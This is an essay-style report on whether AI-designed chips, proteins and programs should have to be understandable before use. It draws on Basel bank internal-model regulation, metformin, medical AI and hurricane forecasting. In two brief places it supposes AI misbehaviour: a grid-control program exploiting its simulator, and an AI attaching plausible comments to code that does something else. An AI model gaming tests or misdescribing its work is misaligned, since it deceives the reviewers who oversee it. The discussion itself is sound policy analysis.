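# Requiring AI designs to be understandable: lessons from banks' internal risk models

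## The question, and how banks came to use their own risk models

AI systems now produce programs, proofs, molecules and electronic circuits that work well but that no person can fully explain. Before one of these designs goes into use, a regulator, a certifier, a company's review team or the customer has to decide whether good performance is enough or whether to insist on understanding the design as well. Bank regulators have faced a version of this choice since the 1990s, when they began to let banks calculate part of their own safety requirements with complex models the banks had built.

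Wireless chips are a practical example of the problem. They contain tiny metal structures, including antennas, filters and power splitters, whose shapes determine how they handle a signal. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had a computer choose the shapes. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, they combined a neural network, which predicted the electrical behaviour of each candidate shape, with an evolutionary algorithm, which generated variations on a design and tested how well each one did. The process took minutes, whereas human designers typically need years of expertise to do this work.

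The resulting shapes look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton professor who led the research, in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. In Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, he explains that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, so human designers build from the bottom up, adding components as needed, while the AI treats the whole chip as a single object. The strangeness is partly deliberate. In a separate paper on antennas, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta set out to find "non-intuitive designs" that might beat the usual templates. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*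 announced a $10 million government-industry programme under Sengupta, and named satellite communication, self-driving cars and health care among the uses for the chips.

Suppose one of these chips passes every test its makers can devise, but nobody can explain why its layout works. May a certifier approve it on performance alone?

In this report, an *AI-designed artifact* is a thing an AI system produces for use, such as a program, proof, circuit, molecule or trained model, as distinct from the AI system itself. The *overseer* is whoever decides whether people may use it. *Legibility* is the degree to which a competent person, given reasonable time, can work out how a design does what it does and when it would fail. Knowing when it would fail matters most to an overseer, because a test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. A *legibility mandate* is a rule that allows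 a design into use only if it meets a stated standard of legibility.

### Understanding the design and understanding the AI

This report is about understanding the designs that AI systems produce. This is easily confused with understanding the systems themselves or the reasoning by which they reached the designs.

Most public discussion of "black box" AI is about the system. *What is AI, what is it not* (2025), a paper on AI in physics, draws a distinction often used in that discussion. A model is interpretable if a human can understand, without other aids, how it makes its predictions. It is merely explainable if researchers must apply additional techniques afterwards to say why it made a particular prediction. Deep neural networks are usually only explainable. The system's reasoning is separate from the system itself. For the Princeton chips, the reasoning would be something like a log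 of the search, with each candidate shape and its score. An engineer could read the entire log, learn that each surviving shape had beaten its rivals, and still not know why the winning shape works.

An overseer can understand an AI system without understanding the designs it produces, or understand a design without understanding the system that produced it. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes how Chenna, a researcher at the University of Southern California, designs chips by guided random search, with no neural network and no training data. An overseer could in principle read every line of such a search program. But a single component in one of Chenna's designs has about 10^324 possible layouts, and knowing how the program searches them does not explain why the layout it chooses performs well.

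The game of Go is the opposite case. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game broke conventions that players learn as children. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes DeepMind's David Silver, who recalled that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. Players now regard the move as reasonable, and top professionals study the opening patterns that a successor program found. The move has become understandable even though AlphaGo's network is no easier to read than it was. So an overseer who finds a design baffling at first needn't conclude that it will stay that way, because study can make it easier to understand.

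The distinction blurs in one case, when the artifact is itself a trained model. Understanding the design then means understanding an AI system, with all the usual difficulties. Banking resembles this case, since banks submit models for approval.

Scientists have their own reasons to want AI they can understand. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) warns that AI for physics may be heading for a "Deep Thought conundrum", named after the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that announces the answer to everything is 42, which its audience cannot understand. The paper's main example of prediction without a formula is AlphaFold, a protein-folding system more accurate than anything decades of human effort had achieved. For a physicist, an answer without understanding is a loss in itself, while an overseer is concerned more narrowly with whether the missing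 understanding hides a way for the design to fail.

### What a bank's capital is for

A bank funds its loans partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with *capital*, which is mostly shareholders' money and profits that the bank has kept. Capital absorbs losses when loans go bad. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 96 from depositors and 4 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 3, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors. If borrowers fail to repay 6, the capital is gone and the bank is 2 short of what it owes depositors. Regulators set a minimum level of capital to make such shortfalls rarer and less damaging.

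How much capital a bank needs depends on what it owns, since a government bond is less likely to default than a loan to a property speculator. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking standards, explains its method in *Finalising Basel III* (2017). Each type of asset has a *risk weight*, a percentage that indicates how risky it is to hold. The bank multiplies the value of each asset by its weight and adds up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*, or RWA. Its capital must be at least a set percentage of that total.

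Here is the sum for one loan of 100, with a risk weight of 50% and a capital requirement of 8%:

- risk-weighted assets: 100 × 50% = 50
- required capital: 50 × 8% = 4

If the weight were 100%, the same loan would need capital of 8. If it were 25%, the loan would need 2, and the bank could make two such loans with the capital that one needed at the original weight. This can happen without any change in the borrower. Whoever controls the risk weight therefore controls how much the bank can lend with a given amount of shareholders' money, and for about twenty years the main dispute in this area has been how much of that control banks should have.

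### From five categories to banks' own models

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt had disturbed currency markets. According to the *History of the Basel Committee*, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements, the Committee's members began to focus on banks' capital in the early 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis had made them worry that large banks' capital was shrinking as international risks grew. They also wanted to stop banks in countries with lenient rules from having an advantage over others.

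The result was the 1988 accord now known as Basel I, which set the 8% minimum. The accord, published as the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), used only five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Debts of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, generally had a weight of zero, and debts of OECD banks had a weight of 20%. Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so the loan in the worked example could be a Basel I mortgage. Debts of ordinary companies had a weight of 100%.

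Basel I was easy to understand, and anyone with the table of weights and a list of a bank's assets could redo the calculation. It was also crude, as the Committee conceded when it wrote of "broad-brush judgements". Banks needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a firm close to bankruptcy. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compare this to a flat tax that penalised banks for holding very safe assets and so distorted their lending.

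In January 1996 the Committee added a capital requirement for market risk, the risk of losses when the prices of shares, bonds, currencies or commodities move. It let banks calculate that requirement with their own value-at-risk models, which estimate the loss that a portfolio is unlikely to exceed over a short period. According to the BIS, this was the first time that regulators accepted banks' own models for calculating capital requirements, and they attached strict conditions. From here on, *internal model* means a risk model that a bank builds and its supervisor approves for calculating the bank's own capital requirement.

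In June 2004, after almost six years of preparation, the Committee released Basel II, which extended the idea to ordinary lending, where the sums are much larger. Banks could either keep to fixed weights under the *standardised approach* or, with their supervisor's explicit approval, use their own ratings of borrowers under the *internal ratings-based (IRB) approach*.

There was a reasonable case for letting banks do this. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, explains that a sophisticated bank may measure risk more precisely than any general rule can, and that the prospect of using its own models gives it a reason to build good ones. The Committee also gave banks a financial incentive. Behn and colleagues note that it calibrated the formula so that capital requirements should be lower under the IRB approach than under the standardised one.

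### Who estimates what

The IRB approach replaces the table of weights with a formula that uses information about each loan. The most important input is the *probability of default* (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year. The next is *loss given default* (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, which depends heavily on collateral. The formula also uses the exposure at default, the amount the borrower will owe at the time of default, and the loan's remaining maturity.

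Suppose a bank has made 1,000 loans of 100, each with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%. In an average year, about ten borrowers default and the bank loses 40 on each, or 400 in all. The bank can plan for this loss, and the rules deal with it separately. The formula sets capital for unexpected losses, such as those in a year when thirty borrowers default.

The IRB approach has two versions, which differ in how many of the inputs come from the bank. The current rules, in the overview chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, divide the work as follows for loans to companies.

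| | Standardised | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | not an input | bank | bank |
| Loss given default | not an input | regulator | bank |
| Exposure at default | regulator's rules | regulator | bank |
| Maturity | not generally an input | regulator | bank |
| Risk weight | regulator's table | regulator's formula | regulator's formula |

Retail lending, such as mortgages and credit cards, has no foundation version, so a bank on the IRB approach must estimate PD, LGD and exposure at default itself.

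Even under the advanced approach, the bank only supplies numbers, which the regulator's formula converts into a capital requirement. Those numbers still matter a great deal. Behn and colleagues point out that the curve from PD to risk weight is steep for the safest borrowers and flattens out for riskier ones. A small downward revision to a good borrower's PD therefore lowers required capital more than the same revision to a bad borrower's.

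These estimates often come from ordinary statistical models. To build a PD model for companies, a bank typically uses regression to relate its records of past defaults to accounting figures such as the equity ratio, sales growth and cash flow. It then applies the fitted model to its current borrowers. Loan officers can overrule a result that looks unreasonable, but if they do so too often, the regulator may ask the bank to revise the model.

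### How a supervisor approves a model

The minimum requirements chapter of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires a bank to show its supervisor that it complies before it starts using its own risk models, and to keep showing it afterwards. The bank needs at least seven grades for borrowers who have not defaulted. Its rating criteria must be "plausible and intuitive", and its written definitions must be clear enough for auditors and supervisors to understand how it assigns ratings and to reproduce the results. The rules therefore require a limited kind of legibility, as well as reasonably accurate estimates. A bank that falls short must present a plan to correct the lapse or show that it is immaterial, and its supervisor may consider demanding extra capital in the meantime.

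Other conditions stop banks from choosing, loan by loan, whichever method requires the least capital. The Basel Committee expects a bank that adopts the IRB approach for part of an asset class, such as residential mortgages, to extend it to the whole class on a timetable agreed with its supervisor. A bank can return to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances, such as after selling much of the relevant business.

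In Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007, supervisors audited banks on site and certified their models portfolio by portfolio. A bank had to prove that it had used a model for its own risk management and credit decisions for at least three years before it could use the model to calculate its capital requirements. Supervisors approved a model only once they were satisfied that it was reliable. The cost kept most banks from applying. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

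According to the same paper, many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all of which the bank must constantly validate and recalibrate and the supervisor must constantly monitor. A competent person could probably understand any one of them, given a few weeks and the data. Understanding a hundred while the bank keeps adjusting them is much harder, and a supervisor oversees many banks. A bank's models can therefore be hard to oversee even if no single one is as mysterious as the Princeton chips.

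### The crisis and the retreat of 2017

The IRB approach was still new when the financial crisis arrived. German banks had been using it for less than two years when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, whereas trading models had been in use for about a decade. BIS attributes the banks' weakness mainly to too much debt and too little liquidity, along with poor governance and badly priced risk. The crisis is therefore rather weak evidence about IRB models in particular. But at its peak, many people inside and outside the industry stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. Later studies found that RWA varied between banks by more than differences in the riskiness of their assets could explain.

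The Committee responded in 2017 by reducing what banks could model. In *Finalising Basel III* it acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set them, and that some assets can't be modelled reliably. Its example was "low-default exposures", such as loans to large companies. These companies default so rarely that there are few defaults from which a bank can estimate a PD or its supervisor can check the estimate.

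The cuts largely followed that reasoning. Banks could no longer use the advanced approach for loans to other financial institutions or to companies in groups with annual revenues above €500 million, though they could still use the foundation approach. They lost the IRB approach entirely for shares. They also lost their models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, system failures and fines, because the Committee judged these losses too hard to predict. Banks kept the advanced approach for mortgages, other retail loans and smaller companies, but had to apply minimum values for PD and other inputs. The Committee also set an *output floor*, which prevents a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure.

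The retreat from internal models may continue. Arnal and Lannoo report that in March 2026 US regulators proposed removing most internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules for the largest American banks, while keeping them for market risk.

### Why banks are a precedent

A bank that asks its supervisor to approve a complicated risk model has built the model, holds the data behind it and employs the people who maintain it, so it knows the model better than the supervisor is ever likely to. It also gains from approval, because a lower risk weight frees capital for more lending. Some banks appear to have taken advantage of this. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically underreported risk. A company that asks an overseer to approve an AI-designed artifact is in much the same position, except that the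 company may not understand the artifact either.

There are four main positions on what the overseer should do. The most permissive is to approve any artifact that does well in testing and in use, whether or not anyone can explain it. The second, a legibility mandate, would require people to understand a design before anyone relies on it. A third, similar to the output floor, is a compromise that would allow opaque designs to be used but cap how much their owners can benefit from them. The fourth is that nobody needs to understand how a design works if a computer can verify, step by step, a proof that it does what a precise statement of its purpose requires.

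## The view that good results are enough

People already rely on many things that work but that nobody can fully explain, including some medicines. Those who would approve an AI-designed artifact on its performance ask why a chip or a program should have to pass a stricter test than a medicine does.

### Metformin and chess engines

Doctors prescribe metformin, a pill that lowers blood sugar, for type 2 diabetes more than any other drug. They have used it since the 1950s, but researchers still disagree about how it works. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute. Before the 1990s, researchers thought the drug mainly helped tissues such as the gut use up glucose. Better measurements then suggested that it stopped the liver from making glucose, perhaps by blocking complex I,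 part of the machinery that turns food into energy inside cells. But blocking complex I takes a concentration of metformin that normal doses produce only in the gut.

Sebo and colleagues argue that metformin acts in the gut. They bred mice whose intestinal cells carried a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin does not affect. Metformin made the gut take up more glucose in ordinary mice but not in the altered mice. *Metformin's Mechanism of Action* instead proposes that the drug makes the body produce more of a natural substance that counteracts cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule.

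Doctors did not wait for an answer before prescribing metformin. A long British trial linked the drug to lower cardiovascular risk, and according to *Meta-Assessment of Metformin Absorption and Disposition Pharmacokinetics in Nine Species*, the American and European diabetes associations have since 2009 recommended it as the first oral treatment.

Metformin had two close chemical relatives, phenformin and buformin, introduced at about the same time. Both carried a high risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood, and most countries took them off the market. Sebo and colleagues found that phenformin lowers blood sugar through the same mechanism as metformin. Someone who knew the mechanism in the 1950s might have predicted that metformin and phenformin would both raise lactate, but would still have needed results from patients to learn that only metformin was safe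 enough to keep. The history also gives some reason to doubt this view, because patients took phenformin until the 1970s, and some were harmed before the evidence was clear.

Chess players place a similar trust in engines, the programs that now beat every human player. A grandmaster preparing for a tournament may adopt a move that an engine recommends without being able to say why it is good. People sometimes work out the reason later, as they did with AlphaGo's 37th move, but players don't wait for that before using a move. The engines' developers also rely on results. The team behind Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, tests a proposed change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one.

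### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used medical examples to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He was answering critics who wanted doctors to avoid AI systems that cannot justify their findings, even if that meant using simpler, less accurate ones. These critics expected experts to be like structural engineers, who can work out from known physics what load a bridge will bear and explain the answer to others.

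London replies that medicine is seldom like that. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. When doctors did have an explanation, they were sometimes badly wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Many expected the supplements to protect them, but they developed more lung cancer than the people who did not take them. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though researchers generally had some reason to think they would work.

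London concludes that in medicine, careful testing is usually better evidence than a good explanation. Insisting on explanations can also harm patients if it means using a less accurate diagnostic test, which misses more disease and sends more healthy people for procedures they don't need. London writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless they have some other benefit that makes up for this harm.

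The best-known counterexample is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that the network was more accurate than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as safer than average. It did so because hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care was keeping them alive. A hospital that relied on the scores to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

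London answers that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, which its data could show. Using it to predict who would die without that care would be a mistake. London's remedy is to name the exact decision a system is for, test it on that decision and restrict it to that use, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants systems to be tested against existing practice before they go into use and audited repeatedly afterwards.

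This seems right but incomplete, because somebody has to notice that the two questions are different. In the pneumonia case, researchers noticed because a more readable model, trained on the same patients, had produced the asthma rule in plain words. A trial in which the network decided who went home might also have exposed the problem, but some patients would have died.

Other ethicists have replied to London that patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output, and that doctors may make better use of a slightly less accurate system if they can interpret it. Some legal and medical scholars are closer to London's view and argue that explanations of black-box systems are worth less than lawmakers suppose. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case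 against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against unexplained medical AI as a whole.

London's argument is also limited to fields where people's knowledge of causes is patchy. London accepts that structural engineering is not one of them. Radio engineering is not one either. The AI-designed Princeton chips obey laws of electromagnetism that physicists have known since the nineteenth century, so a certifier can't excuse a missing explanation by saying the science is immature. Someone who wants to approve the chips on results has to argue instead that the laws are known so well that engineers can simulate and measure what a layout does without understanding why it does it.

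### The regulators' case for internal models

Bank regulators made a similar complaint about Basel I, that its simplicity made it less accurate. *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy* (Weber, 2010) describes capital requirements as a tax on risk as well as a buffer, since a bank has to put up more capital for riskier business. A uniform requirement fails as a tax on risk because it doesn't rise with the risk.

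Under Basel I, a bank needed capital of 8 for any company loan of 100. If capital cost the bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits, this requirement added 0.80 a year to the cost of making the loan. The added cost was the same for a solid manufacturer whose true risk justified capital of 2 as for a struggling firm whose true risk justified 14.

| | Capital justified by risk | Extra cost if capital followed risk | Extra cost under Basel I |
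|---|---|---|---|
| Solid manufacturer | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Struggling firm | 14 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

The rule makes the safe loan 0.60 a year too expensive and the risky loan 0.60 too cheap. If the bank passes these costs on, the manufacturer may borrow elsewhere, for example by selling bonds, while the struggling firm has a strong incentive to stay. The bank can end up with riskier loans and the same capital requirement. Internal models were supposed to correct this by basing the requirement on the risk of each loan.

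Banks grew more complex from the 1970s onwards, and more quickly in the 1990s, as new financial theory and cheaper computing changed their business. Regulators could no longer judge the risks well from outside, and in Weber's account they turned to the banks' own models for the information they lacked. Lower requirements were also meant to reward good risk management, and a bank could use a better model in its own lending decisions. The idea spread beyond banks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a version for large securities firms, and the European Union proposed one for insurers.

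Weber thinks the aim was reasonable but the reform created more problems than it solved. Letting banks help set their own requirements left regulators open to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Under Basel II, supervisors never relied on results alone, since they also wanted rating criteria that were plausible and well documented. The case for Basel II and London's argument share the point that a simple rule everyone understands can also do harm by treating unlike cases alike.

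### A hurricane model, some proteins and an antenna

The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official American storm forecasts, now uses an AI model that its forecasters cannot fully explain. Traditional models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Google DeepMind built the new model by training a neural network on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model can work with data only about a hundredth as fine as traditional models need, and the company says that how it does this is an open research question.

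DeepMind's model has also done well on live storms. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September 2026 the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the NHC's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted a path towards the western Florida Panhandle.

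Forecasters are not entirely happy about relying on AI models they can't explain. In an interview with Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Lowry says, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and adds that nobody knows why they might get one wrong either. But forecasters can find out fairly quickly that a model is wrong. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths very well, but predicted their strength so badly that a forecast based on simple historical averages did better. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that reduced the strength errors by a factor of three when they applied it to the 2025 storms. Nobody had to explain the whole network to find the fault. However, anyone who had judged the model only by its storm tracks would have trusted it too much.

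Human specialists still decide what the NHC publishes. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the NHC began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the aids that blend several models' forecasts. The specialists look at live aircraft and satellite data, and they smooth out the sudden jumps that individual models make from one run to the next. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped about erratically before settling on the eastward shift that the NHC was already making steadily.

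In protein design, results can be useful even when most designs fail. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on designs by the company's models could bind to five targets. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, a partner laboratory made 322 small proteins, of which 35, or about 11%, bound to their target. Eighteen of the 35 bound to a single target, and only one bound to the hardest target. Specialised biology programs had supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which candidates to make.

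Other systems have done better, though on partly different targets. Biohub, a research organisation, reports success rates of 36 to 88% for similar small proteins designed by its specialised model. Anthropic had two independent laboratories make its AI's designs without changes, and the laboratories found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear measurements.

An 11% success rate would be unacceptable for bridges, but it matters little here because a failed protein wastes only a laboratory sample and the test shows which proteins failed. A researcher who accepts the 35 that worked doesn't have to trust the AI. But the test shows only that these proteins bind. OpenAI has not shown that they do anything useful after binding or that they are safe, and a drug regulator would need separate evidence of both.

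NASA had approved a computer-evolved design for space twenty years earlier. Engineers used two evolutionary algorithms to design small antennas for the agency's three Space Technology 5 satellites, and built the best design from each. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed an antenna the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

The engineers then started flight qualification, the testing that hardware must pass before it goes into space. During this testing, the satellites' planned orbit changed, which changed what the antennas had to do. The team adjusted the algorithms, mostly the part that scores each candidate, and evolved new shapes. Within a month, according to Tech Briefs, it had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one and installed flight-qualified versions, and the satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The way the algorithm worked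 did not exempt the new antenna from physical tests, and the first antennas' good results did not carry over to an orbit they had not been designed for.

### When a track record is good evidence

These cases have four things in common, which help to explain why people could rely on results in each of them.

| | Number of trials | Feedback | Harm from one failure | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
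| Chess engine | thousands of games | a clear result after each game | a lost game | fixed rules |
| Metformin | very many patients | hours for blood sugar, years for heart disease | injury to a patient | human biology, which changes slowly |
| Hurricane model | repeated forecasts for every storm | within days | a poor forecast that specialists may correct | fixed physics, slowly changing climate |
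| Protein designs | 322 | a laboratory test | a wasted sample | a controlled laboratory |
| Antenna | repeated measurements of prototypes | within a month | a failed prototype, or a poor radio link in orbit | an orbit known before launch |

The number of trials matters because a short run of successes can be luck, or can miss the conditions under which a design fails. How many trials are enough is a statistical question, and for rare failures the number can be very large.

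Feedback has to be fast, so that people find a fault before they depend on the design everywhere. It also has to be independent of whoever gains from approval. Google can't influence where a storm goes, and the comparison that Lowry reports came from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. A company that tests its own product and publishes only its successes provides much weaker evidence, even if every number it publishes is accurate.

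Harm is bounded when the damage from a failure is limited enough for the people in charge to accept it and learn from it. This is a matter of degree. Drugs related to metformin injured patients, but one patient's reaction did not cause another's, and doctors could stop prescribing the drugs. Finally, a stable environment makes past results relevant to future ones. When ST5's orbit changed, the engineers no longer had that stability, so they tested again.

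Banks' credit models do poorly on most of this list. Large companies seldom default, a serious recession may come once in a decade, and the failure of one big bank can bring down others. Much of the feedback comes from a bank's own records, and next year's economy may be quite different from the one that produced last year's defaults. The 2017 reforms are fairly consistent with this assessment, since they restricted models for large companies more than models for mortgages, where there were many more defaults to learn from.

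### A design with no track record

Suppose an AI system has written an emergency program for a national electricity grid. If a failure starts spreading between power lines, the program has a few seconds to decide which lines to disconnect and which districts to black out to save the rest. Its makers can't explain its choices, but in simulations it saves far more of the grid than the existing scheme.

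This design meets none of the four conditions. Failures on that scale might happen once in several decades, so it would have almost no real trials. After a blackout, engineers could argue for months about whether a different choice would have prevented it. A bad decision could cut off power to tens of millions of people, including those in hospitals. The grid also changes every time somebody connects a solar farm or a data centre. The simulations help, but they contain only the kinds of failure their designers thought of, and the AI system may have found a way to do well in the simulator that wouldn't work on a real grid.

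This view is less permissive than it first sounds. Someone who held it consistently would not approve the program for national use. If good results are what justify relying on a design, then relying on one without relevant results is unjustified, however well it does in simulation.

People who hold this view can still release the design in stages, monitor it and keep the power to withdraw it. The grid operator could first run the program without giving it control of anything and record what it would have done. It could then give the program control of a small island's grid, and later of one region, with engineers ready to switch back to the old scheme. The NHC followed a milder version of this approach when it brought in AI models as one source among several and left the final decision to people.

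Staged release would solve part of the problem, because a failure on an island would do limited harm and the many small faults each year would provide some trials. But handling small faults well is weak evidence about a national collapse, and years of quiet monitoring could make everyone more confident without adding much evidence about the event the program is meant to handle. German banks' credit models had a similar weakness in 2008, when their short record came mostly from good times.

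The power to withdraw a design is useful only if there is something to go back to. The NHC still runs physics-based models, but a grid operator that had let its old scheme lapse and lost the engineers who understood it could not easily return to it. Withdrawal also has to come in time, and a committee can't act within the few seconds a program might take to make its worst mistake. A microbe engineered to spread in the wild might be impossible to withdraw at all. An overseer can't safely build up a track record for a design like that, and would have to refuse it or approve it on grounds other than results.

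## The view that people must understand a design before it is used

An overseer who can't rely on results could rely on an understanding of how the design works. Supporters of a legibility mandate would require that understanding before anyone uses a design, however well it does in tests. Aviation already works partly this way. When the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it considers both test results and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works.

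### Search and design

The aircraft example comes from Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020), an essay arguing that people come to trust complicated things by taking them apart. Flint, an AI safety researcher, contrasts two ways of engineering something. In *search*, people choose a measure of success, have a computer try many candidates, and keep the one with the highest score. Training a neural network and evolving an antenna are both searches. In *design*, people start from materials they understand and divide what they are building into parts as they go.

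A programmer, for example, might write long, tangled code that fetches data from another computer. Once it works, the programmer moves it into a separate function with a one-line description, and can then use the function without remembering what is inside. Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". It must be simple and accurate, meaning that someone can treat the part it describes as if it were that simple without being harmed or surprised.

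Flint defines a *comprehensible* artifact as one that has a helpful story and consists of parts that are also comprehensible, joined by only a limited amount of extra machinery. A car meets this definition because a mechanic can consider the engine separately from the brakes, and then the engine's parts separately from each other. Trees still don't meet it after centuries of study. A neural network that tells cats from dogs has a simple story about what it does, but nobody knows how to divide it into parts with stories of their own.

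Search tends to produce designs that are hard to analyze because most designs that would do a given job have parts that depend on each other in complicated ways. A search that scores candidates only on results does not favor designs that are easier to analyze. This is probably why the Princeton chips look random.

Flint's main example is a program that sorts whole numbers from smallest to largest, in a setting where one mistake could kill people. Engineers could train a neural network to do this, but even if it made no errors in testing, they could not test every possible list. If every list had just ten numbers between 0 and 99, there would be 100^10, or 10^20, possible lists, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. Real lists can also be longer than any the engineers tested.

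The other option is to write the program by hand. A simple version finds the smallest number in the list, moves it to the end of a new list, and repeats until the old list is empty. Each number it moves is no larger than any left in the old list, so the new list must be in order. Most people can follow that argument in a minute, and it applies to lists of every length, including those nobody tested.

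Flint accepts that tests alone can be enough for simple artifacts. Whether they are enough depends on how much of the intended use they can cover. The evolved antenna that NASA flew had an odd shape, yet engineers could measure how well it sent and received signals under the conditions it would meet in orbit. The sorting network has an easily stated task but far too many possible inputs to check.

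An explanation added after a design is finished may not help much. Flint discusses an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained neural networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, would give nearly the same answers. On one task the tree agreed with the network in about 85 to 90% of cases. A doctor could follow the tree easily, but in the other 10 to 15% the network reached the opposite answer for reasons the tree doesn't contain. Flint therefore wants engineers to produce the artifact and its explanation together. The artifact need not be simple enough to understand at a glance, since something like a 3D printer may be baffling on its own but easy to understand with a good manual.

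In 2020 Flint wrote that people had learned to automate search but not design. This is less true now that AI systems write programs in ordinary programming languages, divided into named functions with comments. A reviewer can often examine such a program part by part, much as if a person had written it. But a comment helps the reviewer only if it is accurate, and an AI system can attach a clear, plausible comment to code that does something else.

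### Discoveries that nobody can use

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter worries instead that AI systems doing science may come to express their findings in concepts that don't match human ones, and may write them up for other AI systems to read. Carter writes that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed," because a finding becomes useful only when people turn it into a therapy, a material or a policy, which involves laboratories, clinics and regulators.

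The main risk Carter describes is that good discoveries could go to waste in a mass of AI output that no human institution can read. Carter does not want AI science to slow down, although people sometimes cite arguments like this as a case for caution. Carter calls for new places to store and question AI findings, and for AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries rather than making them.

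Taken literally, Carter's claim is too strong, since doctors have prescribed metformin for decades without agreeing on how it works. Carter, who also uses metformin as an example, points out that it came from a long series of human steps, including herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. By the end, doctors knew what the drug was for and how patients responded to it. That may be all that people strictly need to know about a design before using it. A manufacturer that had only a drawing of a Princeton chip's layout and a table of measurements could still put the chip into a phone. Carter's argument is a good reason to spend money on explaining AI discoveries, but a weaker reason to ban the use of unexplained ones.

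The word "legibility" also appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list legibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They group it with other principles for agents in operation, such as being able to interrupt them. The principle concerns an agent's decisions rather than its products, so an agent could satisfy it and still design a chip that nobody understands.

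### What understanding adds to testing

Supporters of a mandate hope that understanding a design will let people predict what it does in untested conditions, as the argument about the sorting program does. But an explanation can be wrong, as the surgeons' case for radical mastectomy was. Flint's approach is to check each explanation by examining the parts underneath it. People can do this for a sorting program, because they can inspect every step, but surgeons could not do it for their theory of how cancer spreads. Understanding is therefore likely to be more reliable for things people have built from known parts than for drugs.

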